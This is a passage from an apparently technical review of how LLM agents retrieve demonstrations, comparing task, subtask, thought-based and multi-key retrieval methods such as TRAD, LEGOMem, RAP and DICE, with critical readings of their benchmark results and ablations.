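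In a test with Claude 3.7 on 1,000 requests, 67% of the plans were correct without examples. This fell to 58% with examples chosen using ordinary embeddings, but rose to 81% with a method that compares plans as simple sequences of actions and to 87% with TopoSem.

These results probably exaggerate the weakness of ordinary embeddings. The pool consisted of variants a language model had written from the test requests, which makes it close to a pool designed to contain plausible examples. Some variants had the same plan but a completely different story, while others dropped or replaced part of the plan. TopoSem's encoder had also trained on these variants. On 100 requests from outside the training data, TopoSem got 77% right and the action-sequence method got 79%. TopoSem got 52 of the 57 requests that followed a familiar pattern right, but only 25 of the 43 that followed a new one.

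The test checks whether a plan calls the right APIs in the right order, but doesn't run the plan. Even so, it shows that a planner can do worse with examples chosen by wording alone than with no examples.

### Task and subtask keys compared directly

*LEGOMem* (Han, Couturier and colleagues, 2025) compared the two retrieval keys within one system. Its orchestrator assigns subtasks to separate agents for apps such as Word, Excel and email. It writes a plan at the start but chooses each subtask only after getting the results of the previous one, which avoids much of the early commitment in the AppWorld test.

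The pool came from 93 successful runs on OfficeBench, a benchmark of office tasks. A language model rewrote the logs as structured records of plans, tool calls and observations. The coordinator received records of whole tasks, which the program always found by the task description. The app agents received records of subtasks, which it found in one of three ways:

- By task: it took the subtasks from the whole-task records it had already retrieved.
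- By subtask, during the run: it searched again each time the coordinator assigned a subtask.
- By subtask, in advance: a language model drafted a plan from the retrieved tasks, and the program searched with each subtask in the draft.

The table gives the percentage of 152 test tasks solved, averaged over three runs. In the mixed team, GPT-4o is the coordinator and the smaller GPT-4o-mini runs the app agents.

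| Team | Who receives records | By task | By subtask, during the run | By subtask, in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All GPT-4o | Coordinator and app agents | 58.4 | 57.1 | 55.3 |
| All GPT-4o | App agents only | 49.8 | 49.3 | 50.7 |
| Mixed | Coordinator and app agents | 48.0 | 47.6 | 50.2 |
| Mixed | App agents only | 35.3 | 40.4 | 39.7 |

Without any records, the GPT-4o team solved 45.8% of the tasks and the mixed team 35.3%. Searching by subtask was clearly better than searching by task description only when small app agents worked without a coordinator that had seen similar tasks. In that case, subtask records found by task description gave no benefit, while those found by subtask added four or five percentage points, or about seven tasks.

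Most of the benefit came from showing the coordinator whole tasks. When only the coordinator received records, the mixed team solved 47.6% of tasks, almost as many as when every agent received records. Han and colleagues suggest that a coordinator with good examples divides the work well enough to make up for weaker execution. Retrieving by subtask had little advantage here even though the coordinator chose subtasks during the run, so early planning can't be the only thing limiting subtask retrieval.

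Other systems also separate examples for planning from examples for execution. In *H²R* (2025), the planner uses memories of whole tasks, while the executor retrieves memories whose subgoal description resembles that of the current subgoal. *RaDA* (Kim, Bursztyn and colleagues, 2024), an early web agent, used retrieval to help break a task into subtasks.

### Subtask memory for software engineering

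The strongest results for a subtask key come from agents that fix software. *Structurally Aligned Subtask-Level Memory for Software Engineering Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two issues, "Fix Login Button" and "Fix Login Timeout". Their titles are similar, but the first may need a change to the page and the second a change to the server. A third issue, "Modify Search Bar", looks unrelated to either but may need the same edit as "Fix Login Button".

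The agent plans one subtask at a time. Whenever it finishes one, it names the category of the next (analyse, reproduce, edit or verify) and describes that subtask with an objective and some keywords. A program then searches only the stored entries in that category and retrieves the one whose description has the highest cosine similarity to the new description.

After each subtask, the same language model judges whether the work was correct and writes a general lesson, leaving out details such as file paths. The memory stores this lesson instead of the raw steps, so the retrieved entry is not a demonstration in the sense used so far. Entries can also include warnings from failed attempts.

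In one case, multiplying a variable by a polynomial failed in the mathematics library SymPy, but the reverse order worked. Searching by the whole issue returned general advice about parameters and edge cases, while searching by the analysis subtask returned a lesson about this kind of failure, which was to check whether the method that handles the reversed order was missing. The agent then fixed the bug.

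Shen and colleagues tested the method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The memory started empty and grew as the agent worked through the issues. The comparison method also stored written lessons, but it searched for them using the whole issue. Scores are the percentage of issues resolved, averaged over three runs with the issues in different orders.

| Model | No memory | Search by whole issue | Search by subtask |
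|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.3 | 37.8 | 41.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.5 | 55.1 | 60.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.2 | 51.1 | 56.1 |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 63.5 | 63.3 | 65.8 |

For all four models, searching by subtask scored higher than searching by the whole issue, with an average gain of 4.2 points. The gain was smallest for Claude 4.0 Sonnet, the strongest model tested, and much stronger models are now available.

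Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Version | Issues resolved (%) |
|---|---|
| No memory | 52.2 |
| Instructions to work in the four categories, but no memory | 53.2 |
| Memory of raw trajectories | 53.4 |
| Memory of lessons, without the category filter | 53.8 |
| Full method | 56.1 |

Raw trajectories scored only 0.2 points higher than the instructions alone, a difference of one issue. In this test, retrieving demonstrations by subtask therefore helped little until the stored runs had been turned into lessons. Removing the category filter lost most of the gain. Scores varied by about a point between runs of the full method, so the small differences among the three middle rows mean little.

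### When the subtask is a good key

Searching by subtask makes most sense when the same subtasks recur in different tasks, as logging in to an app does. Software issues are more varied. About half of the lessons that Shen and colleagues' agent retrieved were used only once, although the 100 most popular accounted for a third of all retrievals. The pool also has to be large enough to contain a match. In one run, the agent with memory resolved slightly fewer of the first 200 issues than the agent without it, but 19 more of the last 200.

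The boundaries between subtasks need to be clear too. Yang and colleagues describe a task that asks for the total number of comments on a forum's 30 most-commented posts. One plan is to open those 30 posts, and another is to visit every page of the forum's listing and sort the posts later. If the runs in the pool are divided one way and the planner divides the task the other way, the search may miss a useful demonstration. Fixed categories reduce this problem in software engineering, where most fixes go through the same few stages.

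Finally, the plans have to be reliable. In the tests by Erdogan and colleagues, a trained agent without a planner solved 37.0% of the WebArena-Lite tasks. An executor trained on the same tasks solved 23.6% with plans from an untrained planner and 43.6% with plans from a well-trained one. If the planner is poor, it is probably better to leave it out and search with something the agent writes anyway, such as its latest thought.

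## Choosing single steps by the agent's thought

When a program uses the agent's latest thought as the retrieval key, it searches at every step and returns single steps from stored runs, usually with a step or two around them. The agent doesn't need a planner, and the key reflects what the agent has seen so far. But because the agent writes the key, a mistaken thought may lead the search to return steps that match the mistake.

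Zhou and colleagues believed their method, TRAD, was the first to search this way for agents. The name stands for "thought retrieval and aligned decision", the method's two parts.

### Labelling stored steps with thoughts

The search compares the agent's current thought with the thoughts stored for earlier steps, so every stored step needs a thought. Most recordings of expert runs contain only what the expert saw and did. Zhou and colleagues therefore had people write thoughts for a small number of stored steps, then used these as examples for a language model that wrote the rest. For each step, they gave the model the expert's action and asked it for a reason.

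In ALFWorld, a thought briefly records where the agent is, which relevant objects it has found and what it is carrying, then states what to do next. In one of the handwritten examples, the agent is at a toilet, holding a spray bottle from a cabinet, and must next put the bottle down. On Mind2Web, a thought names the next action and its purpose, such as clicking a link to reach a section of the site. Searching by such a thought is close to searching by the planned action, as the computer-use agent in *OS-Marathon* does.

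Because the labelling model is given the correct action, its thoughts always agree with what the expert did, but some are thoughts an agent would be unlikely to have at that point. In one stored ALFWorld run, where the task is to put a soap bottle on a toilet, the labelled thought notes that the bottle is more likely to be in a cabinet, on the countertop or in a sink, and then decides to start with the garbage can. The expert had gone straight to the garbage can, where the bottle was, so the model had to produce a reason for starting there. A new agent in the same position would probably plan to open a cabinet, and its thought might match a different stored step.

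Other researchers have used models to add thoughts to finished actions, but to create training data. In *AgentTuning* (2023), GPT-4 supplied thoughts for trajectories that lacked them, so that all the training data followed the ReAct format. *ReAct Meets ActRe* (2024) had a second model write reasons for randomly chosen actions. In one WebShop task, the trained agent bought the first item on the page and earned two thirds of the reward. In a later run, it opened the same item but then went back to look at others, and the second model wrote the reason for going back.

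### From a thought to an action

With the pool labelled, TRAD goes through the following stages at each step of a new run:

1. Provide examples for writing the thought. These are whole trajectories that the program retrieves by task description, as Synapse does.
2. Write the thought. The model sees the task, the current observation and the examples, but of course not the correct action.
3. Search by thought. An encoder embeds the new thought, and the program takes the K stored steps whose thoughts have the highest cosine similarity to it. Each must come from a different trajectory.
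4. Add neighbouring steps. The program extends each match by up to B earlier steps and F later ones from the same trajectory.
5. Mark the positions. The matching step gets the number 0, the one before it −1 and the one after it 1. A sentence in the prompt explains the numbers.
6. Align the history. The program adds the agent's own last B + F steps before the current observation, so that the model sees the current run as a short sequence too.
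7. Choose the action. A second call to the model, with the matched steps as its demonstrations, returns the action.

The paper condenses this into one expression:

aₜ ~ LLM( AD( TR(τₜ, M), ξ, o₀…oₜ, a₀…aₜ₋₁ ) )

Here τₜ is the thought at step t, M is the labelled pool and ξ is the task. TR is the search in stage 3, and AD covers stages 4 to 6. The o's and a's are the observations and actions so far. The whole trajectories from stage 1 don't appear in the expression, because they affect the action only through the thought.

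For example, when the task was to find sources of potassium for toddlers, Synapse retrieved trajectories about puzzles, children's books and dog food. The correct action was to click a link labelled "Toddler".

TRAD used irrelevant trajectories like these only as examples for writing a thought, which was to click the "Toddler" link to reach the toddler section. It then retrieved three expert steps with similar thoughts: hovering over "BABY" to find the toddler collection, clicking "KIDS" to begin a search in that section, and hovering over "BABY" to see baby products. All three show how to open part of a website through its menu, and TRAD clicked the correct link.

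The matches are clearly better than puzzles and dog food. But the example doesn't show that the agent needed them, because it had already named the correct link in its thought.

### Results on household, web and office tasks

The results date from early 2024, and much stronger models have since replaced those tested. On ALFWorld, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4 with two demonstrations and averaged three runs. TRAD finished 96.8% of the games, while the best alternative, a ReAct agent given two whole trajectories retrieved by task description, finished 93.8%. Both agents wrote their thoughts the same way and used the same pool of demonstrations, so they differed mainly in what the prompt contained when the model chose an action.

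TRAD's four-game lead looks fairly consistent, since its worst run (94.8%) was better than the best run of any other method (94.0%). About two of the four games came from tasks that involve putting two objects somewhere, which Zhou and colleagues regard as the hardest in the benchmark. TRAD succeeded on 98.0% of these tasks and the ReAct agent on 86.3%. A step-level search can help when the agent gets to the second object, without showing the first half of a stored run again.

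On Mind2Web, with GPT-3.5 and three demonstrations, TRAD got 28.0% of steps right and Synapse got 26.6%. TRAD completed 2.1% of whole tasks and Synapse 1.6%, a difference of about seven tasks out of 1,341. Nearly all of the improvement in step success came from new subject areas, where retrieval by task description had given no clear benefit. TRAD led by 2.1 points there and by only 0.2 on familiar websites.

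TRAD's largest gains came at an insurance company with about 170 million customers, which began using it for office work in December 2023. Zhou and colleagues tested it on four websites, with 100 stored trajectories and 20 new tasks for each. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. In the first three columns of results, the agent receives single steps without the steps around them.

| Website | Random steps | Random steps from relevant trajectories | Steps matched by thought | Full TRAD |
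|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (filling in forms) | 50 | 45 | 80 | 80 |
| 2 (advanced search) | 90 | 85 | 85 | 90 |
| 3 (advanced search) | 85 | 80 | 85 | 100 |
| 4 (filling in forms) | 35 | 35 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 65.0 | 61.3 | 72.5 | 92.5 |

The increase from 65.0% to 92.5% amounts to 22 more completed tasks out of 80. Matching by thought completed nine more tasks than choosing random steps from relevant trajectories, seven of them on the first website. The neighbouring steps and aligned history added another 16, of which 12 were on the fourth website. With so few websites, the averages depend heavily on one or two of them.

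The test also didn't include whole trajectories, because the pages were too large for whole trajectories to fit in a prompt. It therefore shows only that TRAD is much better than randomly chosen steps, which are a fairly weak baseline. TRAD took 11.7% longer to run than the agent with random steps.

### What the neighbouring steps contribute

Zhou and colleagues removed some parts of the method and repeated the Mind2Web test to find out which parts mattered. The table lists their results from the simplest version to the full one, with whole-trajectory retrieval for comparison. Scores are the percentage of correct steps.

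| What the agent sees | Familiar websites | New websites | New subject areas | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random steps | 24.7 | 19.1 | 22.9 | 22.7 |
| Random steps from relevant trajectories | 26.0 | 20.5 | 23.1 | 23.4 |
| Steps matched by thought, without neighbours | 28.4 | 20.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Matched steps, neighbours and position marks | 31.1 | 22.2 | 24.9 | 25.9 |
| Matched steps, neighbours and aligned history | 30.5 | 22.3 | 27.2 | 27.2 |
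| Full TRAD | 30.8 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Whole trajectories by task (Synapse) | 30.6 | 23.4 | 25.9 | 26.6 |

Matching steps by thought helps little on its own. It scores 24.5%, which is 1.1 points better than picking steps at random from relevant trajectories and 2.1 points worse than showing those trajectories whole. On new websites it is no better than random selection. Evidently, a step that matches the agent's thought can be a plausible example without being a helpful one, as a whole trajectory can.

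The other 3.5 points come from the neighbouring steps and aligned history that the program adds around the match. On familiar websites, the neighbouring steps account for all of the improvement. On new subject areas, they add only about one point, and the history adds another three.

The aligned history consists of the agent's own recent steps, not demonstrations. TRAD's basic prompt for Mind2Web leaves these steps out, except for a list of past actions, while Synapse's prompt includes a shortened version of the earlier observations. Some of the gain from aligned history may therefore come from restoring information that the agent should have had anyway. Without aligned history, TRAD scored 25.9%, slightly less than Synapse.

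The ablation also lacks a version that adds neighbouring steps to randomly chosen steps from relevant trajectories. Every version with neighbours also matched by thought, because Zhou and colleagues considered the rest of the method to depend on that search, but a program can add neighbours to random steps just as easily. The published results are compatible with the missing version scoring 27%, which would mean the thought contributes very little, or 24%, which would mean the neighbours are useful mainly when the match is good.

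Including the steps after a match helped more than including the steps before it. Zhou and colleagues varied the number of neighbouring steps from zero to four in one direction at a time, and two later steps with no earlier ones worked best. They suggest that the thought already sums up the past, so the agent lacks information about what comes next. Adding more steps didn't help, and a long run of earlier steps removed some of TRAD's advantage. Varying the number of matches, K, from one to five made little difference. With five whole trajectories, Synapse's prompt often exceeded the model's length limit.

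### Later tests of step-level retrieval

Outside researchers got less favourable results. *SkillGen* (Ding, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with TRAD and Synapse on ALFWorld, BabyAI and ScienceWorld. In BabyAI, the agent finds its way around a grid of rooms, and in ScienceWorld it carries out school science tasks in a text game. Each cell gives the percentage of tasks completed with TRAD's single steps, then the percentage with three whole trajectories from Synapse.

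| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 22.4 / 19.4 | 35.8 / 47.0 | 16.4 / 17.8 |
| BabyAI | 19.7 / 28.6 | 34.8 / 38.4 | 30.4 / 38.4 |
| ScienceWorld | 4.4 / 5.5 | 8.8 / 10.1 | 29.0 / 32.4 |

TRAD did worse in eight of the nine comparisons. It averaged 22.4%, the same as one whole trajectory, while three trajectories averaged 26.4%. However, this wasn't a faithful copy of TRAD, because the agents chose actions without writing thoughts first and the program retrieved pairs of observations and actions. The results are therefore evidence about showing an agent isolated steps, but only weak evidence about using the thought as a key.

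Ding and colleagues think that steps retrieved this way are too disconnected to guide an agent. Their method keeps one short sequence of effective actions in the prompt for the whole run. At each step, a program looks up the agent's last action and adds a note of what usually comes before and after it. With the same three models, the method completed 55.2%, 53.8% and 29.8% of the ALFWorld tasks. Although it had the advantage of labels marking each task's subgoals, the result fits the Mind2Web ablation, where single steps were of limited use without some context from the surrounding steps.

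Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *DICE*, tested whether it helps to choose demonstrations again at every step. They applied the same selection method either once at the start or before every action, using complete trajectories as demonstrations in both cases. A small language model summarised what an agent could learn from each stored trajectory and from the current run so far. The program then picked the trajectories whose summaries had the highest cosine similarity to the current run's summary. The experiment used a ReAct agent with GPT-3.5.

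| Demonstrations | HotpotQA (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ReAct agent's usual ones | 32.1 | 57.5 | 28.0 |
| Nearest by task | 34.7 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| Chosen by summary, once | 36.3 | 61.2 | 31.3 |
| Chosen by summary, at every step | 41.4 | 67.9 | 35.0 |

Choosing demonstrations again at every step added between 3.7 and 6.7 points; on ALFWorld, the gain was nine games. One of the paper's examples suggests why. The agent had to name the mother of a Texas businessman who had co-founded a company called Ignite! Learning, Inc. It searched for the company's full name and found nothing. Without new demonstrations, it then searched for the company's co-founders and for notable people connected with it, and eventually gave up. With them, it shortened the search to "Ignite! Learning", found the name Neil Bush, and correctly answered that his mother was Barbara Bush. A program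 choosing demonstrations from the question alone could not have predicted that the agent would need an example of a failed search.

These results support updating the demonstrations during a run, but not cutting them down to single steps, since Wang and colleagues kept the trajectories whole. They also didn't test retrieving demonstrations by the agent's thought.

### Snippets on AppWorld

Gupta and colleagues tested a simpler version of thought retrieval on AppWorld. Their stored steps came from a ReAct agent, so they already had thoughts and didn't need labelling. After each step of a new run, the program compares the agent's latest thought with all the stored thoughts by BERTScore-Recall and keeps up to two matches that score at least 0.85. For each match, it shows the agent a snippet containing the stored task's statement, the matching step and the step after it. The snippets appear only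 in the next call.

TRAD has the model write a thought, searches with it, and then prompts the model for the action that goes with that thought. Gupta and colleagues instead search with a thought the agent has already acted on, so the snippets help with the next thought and action. This avoids the extra call to the model, but means that the second step of a snippet matters most.

Suppose an agent has just thought "I need to read the documentation for the Venmo login API" and then printed the documentation. A matching snippet shows another agent reading the same documentation and then logging in with the right arguments. The first agent can now imitate that login. If the printing had failed, the search would have returned the same snippet, because the thought was written before the result came back.

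According to the paper, snippets generally improved the success of both GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, though by less than whole trajectories did. They also helped on the challenge set, which has unfamiliar apps. They did not help when the prompt already contained the best pair of trajectories. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

| Demonstrations | Normal test: tasks (%) | Normal test: scenarios (%) | Challenge set: tasks (%) | Challenge set: scenarios (%) |
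|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed trajectory | 50.6 | 30.4 | 33.6 | 18.0 |
| Two trajectories, chosen as a set | 65.8 | 53.6 | 38.7 | 24.8 |
| The same two, plus snippets | 65.8 | 53.6 | 38.2 | 23.4 |

On the normal test, the scores with and without snippets are identical. On the challenge set, snippets lowered the scores by about two tasks out of 417 and two scenarios out of 139, which is too little to suggest real harm. The gains that Gupta and colleagues describe must therefore come from agents with fewer or less suitable trajectories. Snippets likely didn't help here because they come from the same 141 stored runs as the trajectories, and two well-chosen trajectories probably already include most of the steps that a snippet could add.

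The paper reports a more impressive result for GPT-4o-mini. With two set-selected trajectories and snippets, it solved 14.3 percentage points more tasks than with one fixed trajectory, and took 40% fewer steps. This result is harder to interpret because the comparison changes the trajectories and adds the snippets at the same time. For GPT-4o, changing the trajectories alone added 15.2 points, so the snippets may have contributed little to GPT-4o-mini's gain as well.

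Gupta and colleagues conclude that it is best to use as many whole trajectories as possible and then add a few snippets. The results in the table don't support adding the snippets. In the abstract, they more modestly suggest using snippets in place of an additional trajectory. That is easier to defend, because a snippet adds far less text to the prompt than a trajectory.

### When the thought is wrong

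Searching by thought is somewhat circular, because the search relies on the agent's account of what to do, and the agent needs demonstrations because it may not know what to do. TRAD's stored thoughts come from a model that could see the correct action, but the agent has to write its own thought without seeing that action. It does so using trajectories retrieved by task description, the method TRAD was meant to improve on.

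Zhou and colleagues reply that a wrong thought does limited damage because it only directs the search. The agent chooses its action after seeing what experts did, and the neighbouring steps give it more chances to notice a mistake.

The TRAD paper's main example is the New York pollutants task, on which Synapse failed. The thought TRAD generated was wrong, but the search still found steps that involved finding something in New York. From these steps, the agent learned to type the city's name into the text box.

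The TRAD paper also points to the ReAct agents in the Mind2Web test, which wrote similar thoughts but scored only 22.7% and 23.4%. TRAD reached 28.0%, so it apparently made better use of imperfect thoughts. But most of that difference came from the neighbouring steps and the aligned history, since the version that only searched by thought scored 24.5%.

How well the reply works probably depends on the kind of mistake. In the New York case, the search still found relevant steps. But if a household agent wrongly believes it has washed a mug, the search will return steps in which someone puts a clean mug on a shelf, and the steps after them will show the end of the task. None of these would prompt the agent to go back to the sink. The ALFWorld thoughts may prevent some such errors by listing where the agent is and what it is holding, but they don't record whether an object is clean.

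Mind2Web could be used to measure how much wrong thoughts lower TRAD's accuracy, because the correct action is known for every test step. A model could label the test steps with thoughts in the same way as the stored steps, and TRAD's accuracy when searching with those thoughts could be compared with its accuracy when searching with the agent's own. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a test, but they acknowledge that TRAD depends heavily on the quality of the thoughts and that the model needs at least a decent understanding of the task.

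Results on Mind2Web also understate the problem, because a wrong thought there can affect only one step. In a live run, a wrong action changes what the agent sees next, and the next search depends on that. TRAD did very well on ALFWorld, which is a live test, but it used GPT-4 and the tasks were of only six types.

A minimum similarity, such as the 0.85 that Gupta and colleagues use, removes weak matches, but it doesn't catch a wrong thought that closely resembles a stored one, as the thought about the clean mug would. *Learning How to Remember* (2026) argues more broadly that methods that retrieve past experience, including search by thought, often rely on surface similarity and can mislead an agent when the task or environment changes.

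Newer methods change how the query is produced or when the search result appears. In *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026), the program interrupts a reasoning model with a sentence about searching for a similar, more basic problem that could help with the current step. The model continues from there, and the program uses its next sentence as the query. The program compares the query with short stored questions, each paired with a written procedure. The model therefore only has to ask about what it needs, without naming the right action, though it can still ask the wrong question.

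*REM* (Chen, Herrero-Vidal and colleagues, 2026) uses a failed validation, rather than the agent's reasoning, to decide when to show details. Its coding agent sees a short summary of a related earlier bug fix from the start. The program shows the raw record of edits and tests only after the agent first fails a validation, and removes it after one showing. On 99 bug-fixing tasks, each attempted three times, the agent succeeded in 27.6% of attempts with this method, 26.9% with the summary alone and 24.9% with neither. The raw record therefore added only about two successes in 297 attempts. Showing a whole earlier trajectory at the start didn't help, even when it was the right one.

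*MemHarness* (2026) deals with wrong matches more directly. Its agent writes a query to retrieve a past experience, then compares the situation in that experience with its own. If the two are close enough for the experience to be useful, the agent adapts it to the current situation. Otherwise, the agent ignores it and relies on its own reasoning. In the case of the unwashed mug, this comparison could reveal the error, as long as the record of the current run shows that the agent never went to the sink.

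## Matching on several parts of the agent's state

A thought can leave out important details, such as whether a mug is clean, and a task description leaves out everything that has happened since the run began. Some programs therefore compare several parts of the agent's state at once. They may score the similarity of the goal, the plan and the current thought separately and average the scores, or have a language model rewrite the whole history as one short text. Others use keys that the agent did not write, such as a map of the objects around it. Few experiments vary one part at a time, so it is often hard to tell which part caused a good result.

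### Averaging over the goal, plan and thought

*JARVIS-1* (2023), a Minecraft agent, stored each memory under both the task and what it could see at the time. In *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents For Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) match on up to three texts at once. Their agent writes a plan at the start of the run, then at each step writes a thought in one model call and chooses an action in another.

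| What the model writes next | Texts used in the search |
|---|---|
| Plan | Goal |
| First thought | Goal, plan and first observation |
| Each action | Goal, plan and current thought |
| Each later thought | No new search; the demonstrations from the previous action stay |

A run of 15 steps therefore takes 17 searches. The observation is used as a search key only once. If an action fails later in the run, the failure doesn't affect the search until the agent writes a thought about it, and the agent writes that thought with the old demonstrations still in the prompt.

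Every stored trajectory includes its own goal, plan, observations and thoughts, so each text from the current run has a counterpart in the pool. The program takes the cosine distance for each pair, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity, and averages the distances. When the agent is about to act, the result is

distance = 1 − ⅓ · [ cos(g, g′) + cos(p, p′) + cos(r, r′) ]

where g is the goal, p the plan and r the thought, and the primes mark the stored versions. The program returns snippets from the trajectories with the lowest average distance, which are also the ones with the highest average similarity.

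Suppose the task is to put a clean mug on the shelf. The agent is holding a dirty mug and thinks, "I have the mug. Next I need to take it to the sink." The similarities below are invented, and the thought column gives the best match within each stored run.

| Stored run | Goal | Plan | Thought | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Put a mug on the shelf | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| B: Clean a plate and put it in the cabinet | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
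| C: Fill a mug with water for the plant | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

A search by goal alone picks A, in which the agent never goes to a sink. A search by thought alone picks C, in which the agent takes a mug to the sink but fills it instead of washing it. Averaging the two similarities picks B, which shows the agent how to wash something and put it away.

Averaging can also rank the wrong demonstration first. Suppose the agent had written a careless plan with only two steps, finding the mug and putting it on the shelf. The plan similarity might then rise to 0.95 for A and fall to 0.65 for B. A would score 0.82 and B 0.73, although B still matches what the agent is doing now much better. The agent writes its plan from the goal, so these two keys largely repeat the same information, yet together they make up two thirds of the score. In this example, B would score higher only if the thought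 made up at least 48% of the total.

Weighting the parts of the state equally doesn't guarantee that they influence retrieval equally. If most thoughts in the pool read alike ("Next I need to…") while the goals vary widely, the goal will determine the results of most searches.

One alternative is to keep the searches separate. *HiPlan* (2025) retrieves at the level of both the whole task and its milestones, or intermediate goals. It argues that retrieving only full examples can add noise and make an agent less flexible. Another option is to filter by one key and rank the remaining examples by another, as Shen and colleagues did with their categories of software subtasks.

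In their main experiments, Sarukkai and colleagues keep this search fixed and change the pool of demonstrations, so their reported gains don't show how much the extra keys contribute.

### Changing one key at a time

Kagaya, Thong and colleagues (2024), in *RAP*, did vary the key. Their agent also starts with a plan, and whenever it writes a thought, the model shortens the thought into a key. A thought about finding a watch becomes "search watch", and a thought about putting down a spray bottle becomes "action put". The program then scores every stored trajectory:

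score = w₁ · sim(task, task′) + w₂ · sim(plan, plan′) + w₃ · maxⱼ sim(key, sⱼ′)

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ depend on the environment. For a "search" key, sⱼ′ runs over the stored observations, since a watch would appear in an observation. For an "action" key, it runs over the stored actions. Because of the maximum, a trajectory needs only one step that matches well.

The agent then sees snippets from around the matching steps. In ALFWorld, an action key retrieves four snippets with up to ten steps on either side of the match, and a search key retrieves eight snippets with up to five on either side. Either way, the prompt holds at most 80 to 90 stored steps.

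In one ALFWorld game, the task was to clean a cloth and put it in a cabinet. A ReAct agent found the cloth and went to both sinks, but the game reported nothing on them. The agent concluded that it needed a source of water, went to the toilet and eventually failed. Kagaya and colleagues' agent also saw nothing on the first sink. But it had just searched with the key "action clean", and its next action was to clean the cloth there, which worked.

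To test the keys, they ran several versions on the 134 ALFWorld games with GPT-3.5, allowing up to three attempts at each game.

| Version | Games finished | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 70 | 52.2 |
| Key compared with actions only | 110 | 82.1 |
| Key compared with observations only | 113 | 84.3 |
| Key compared with either, depending on its type | 115 | 85.8 |
| Images in place of written observations | 116 | 86.6 |

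Switching between actions and observations gained only two games over observations alone and five over actions alone, though Kagaya and colleagues take this as evidence for switching. The gain is probably small because the agent usually sees an object just before picking it up, so a search for "watch" finds nearly the same part of a trajectory in either the actions or the observations. Almost every ALFWorld task ends with putting something somewhere, so a key such as "action put" probably helps more with choosing the part of a trajectory than with choosing the trajectory.

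No version left out the current situation altogether, so the test doesn't show how much matching on it adds to matching on the task and plan. The large lead over ReAct doesn't show this either, because the retrieval agent could draw on games it had solved in earlier rounds, while a ReAct agent probably gained little from trying again with GPT-3.5 set to choose the most probable text each time. In a simpler test, with one attempt per game and a pool built from 1,000 training tasks, retrieval raised success from 44.0% to 63.4%, or by 26 games. This gain still combines the effects of the pool and the search.

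The keys made even less difference in WebShop, where the small model Llama 2 13B attempted 100 purchases. It succeeded 31 times with ReAct, 33 times when the search used actions, and 33 times when the search used observations as well. Matching by product category gave 35 successes. Another version also considered how each stored action related to its own shopping request, since the right product to click on depends on what the customer asked for. That version gave 34 successes, and combining all of these gave 36.

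### Rewriting the history as one key

Wang and colleagues used DICE to test choosing demonstrations again at every step. The method combines the parts of the agent's state before the search instead of averaging afterwards. It compares a summary of the current run with summaries of stored runs. These summaries contain "transferable knowledge", meaning whatever would also be useful in another task. DICE needs no weights, but it depends on the small model that writes the summaries, Gemma 2 2B, to identify what matters.

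The reasoning behind this starts with a causal diagram in which transferable knowledge influences both what happens in a demonstration and what the agent should do next. The demonstration also reflects incidental details, such as which drawer a pen was in, that have no bearing on the new task. Putting the demonstration in the prompt can make these details seem relevant. Statisticians call this conditioning on a collider, a variable with two causes. Someone who knows the total of two unrelated numbers can work out one from the other. Similarly, knowing the demonstration links its incidental details to the next action.

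Wang and colleagues therefore want demonstrations whose summaries leave out incidental details but help predict the next action. They express this as an information bottleneck, an objective that trades compression against usefulness. The program should choose the demonstration d with the lowest value of

J(d) = I(d; TK_d) − β · I(TK_d; Aₜ)

Here TK_d is the transferable knowledge in d, Aₜ is the agent's next action, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much knowing either X or Y reduces uncertainty about the other, and is zero if they are unrelated. The first term penalises a summary that keeps too much of the demonstration, and the second rewards one that helps predict the action.

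A program can't calculate J directly, so Wang and colleagues simplify it in three stages:

1. Drop the first term. The same small model writes every summary, so they assume that I(d; TK_d) is the same for all demonstrations. What remains is to maximise I(TK_d; Aₜ).
2. Replace the next action. The agent hasn't chosen Aₜ yet, so the program uses TKₜ, the transferable knowledge that the small model extracts from the history so far.
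3. Estimate the mutual information. They use InfoNCE, a standard estimate based on similarities:

log [ exp(sim(TK_d, TKₜ)) / Σ exp(sim(TK_d′, TKₜ)) ]

The sum runs over all demonstrations d′ in the pool, so it is the same for every d the program scores. The demonstration with the highest cosine similarity to TKₜ therefore always gets the highest value, which means the program runs an ordinary nearest-neighbour search on rewritten texts.

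### Whether the guarantee covers the method

Wang and colleagues state that their criterion comes with a formal guarantee of better performance. The guarantee concerns the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a predictor does on new cases than on the cases it learned from. For a predictor that learns from n cases, with an encoder that turns each input X into a representation T, a theorem limits the gap Δ to roughly

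Δ ≤ √( I(X; T | Y) / n )

where Y is the correct output, and the exact statement includes constants and logarithmic factors. To connect this with J, they set β to 1 and use the identity

I(d; TK_d) − I(TK_d; Aₜ) = I(d; TK_d | Aₜ)

This holds if the summary depends only on the demonstration, as it does when the small model writes the summary. A demonstration with a lower J then has a tighter limit on the gap.

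The theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent will perform well. A predictor that gives the same useless answer every time does equally badly on old and new cases, so its gap is about zero. A tighter upper limit on the gap doesn't ensure a smaller gap either. The theorem also applies to a predictor that learns from independent cases, but the agent's model isn't trained on the pool, and each step of a run depends on the earlier ones.

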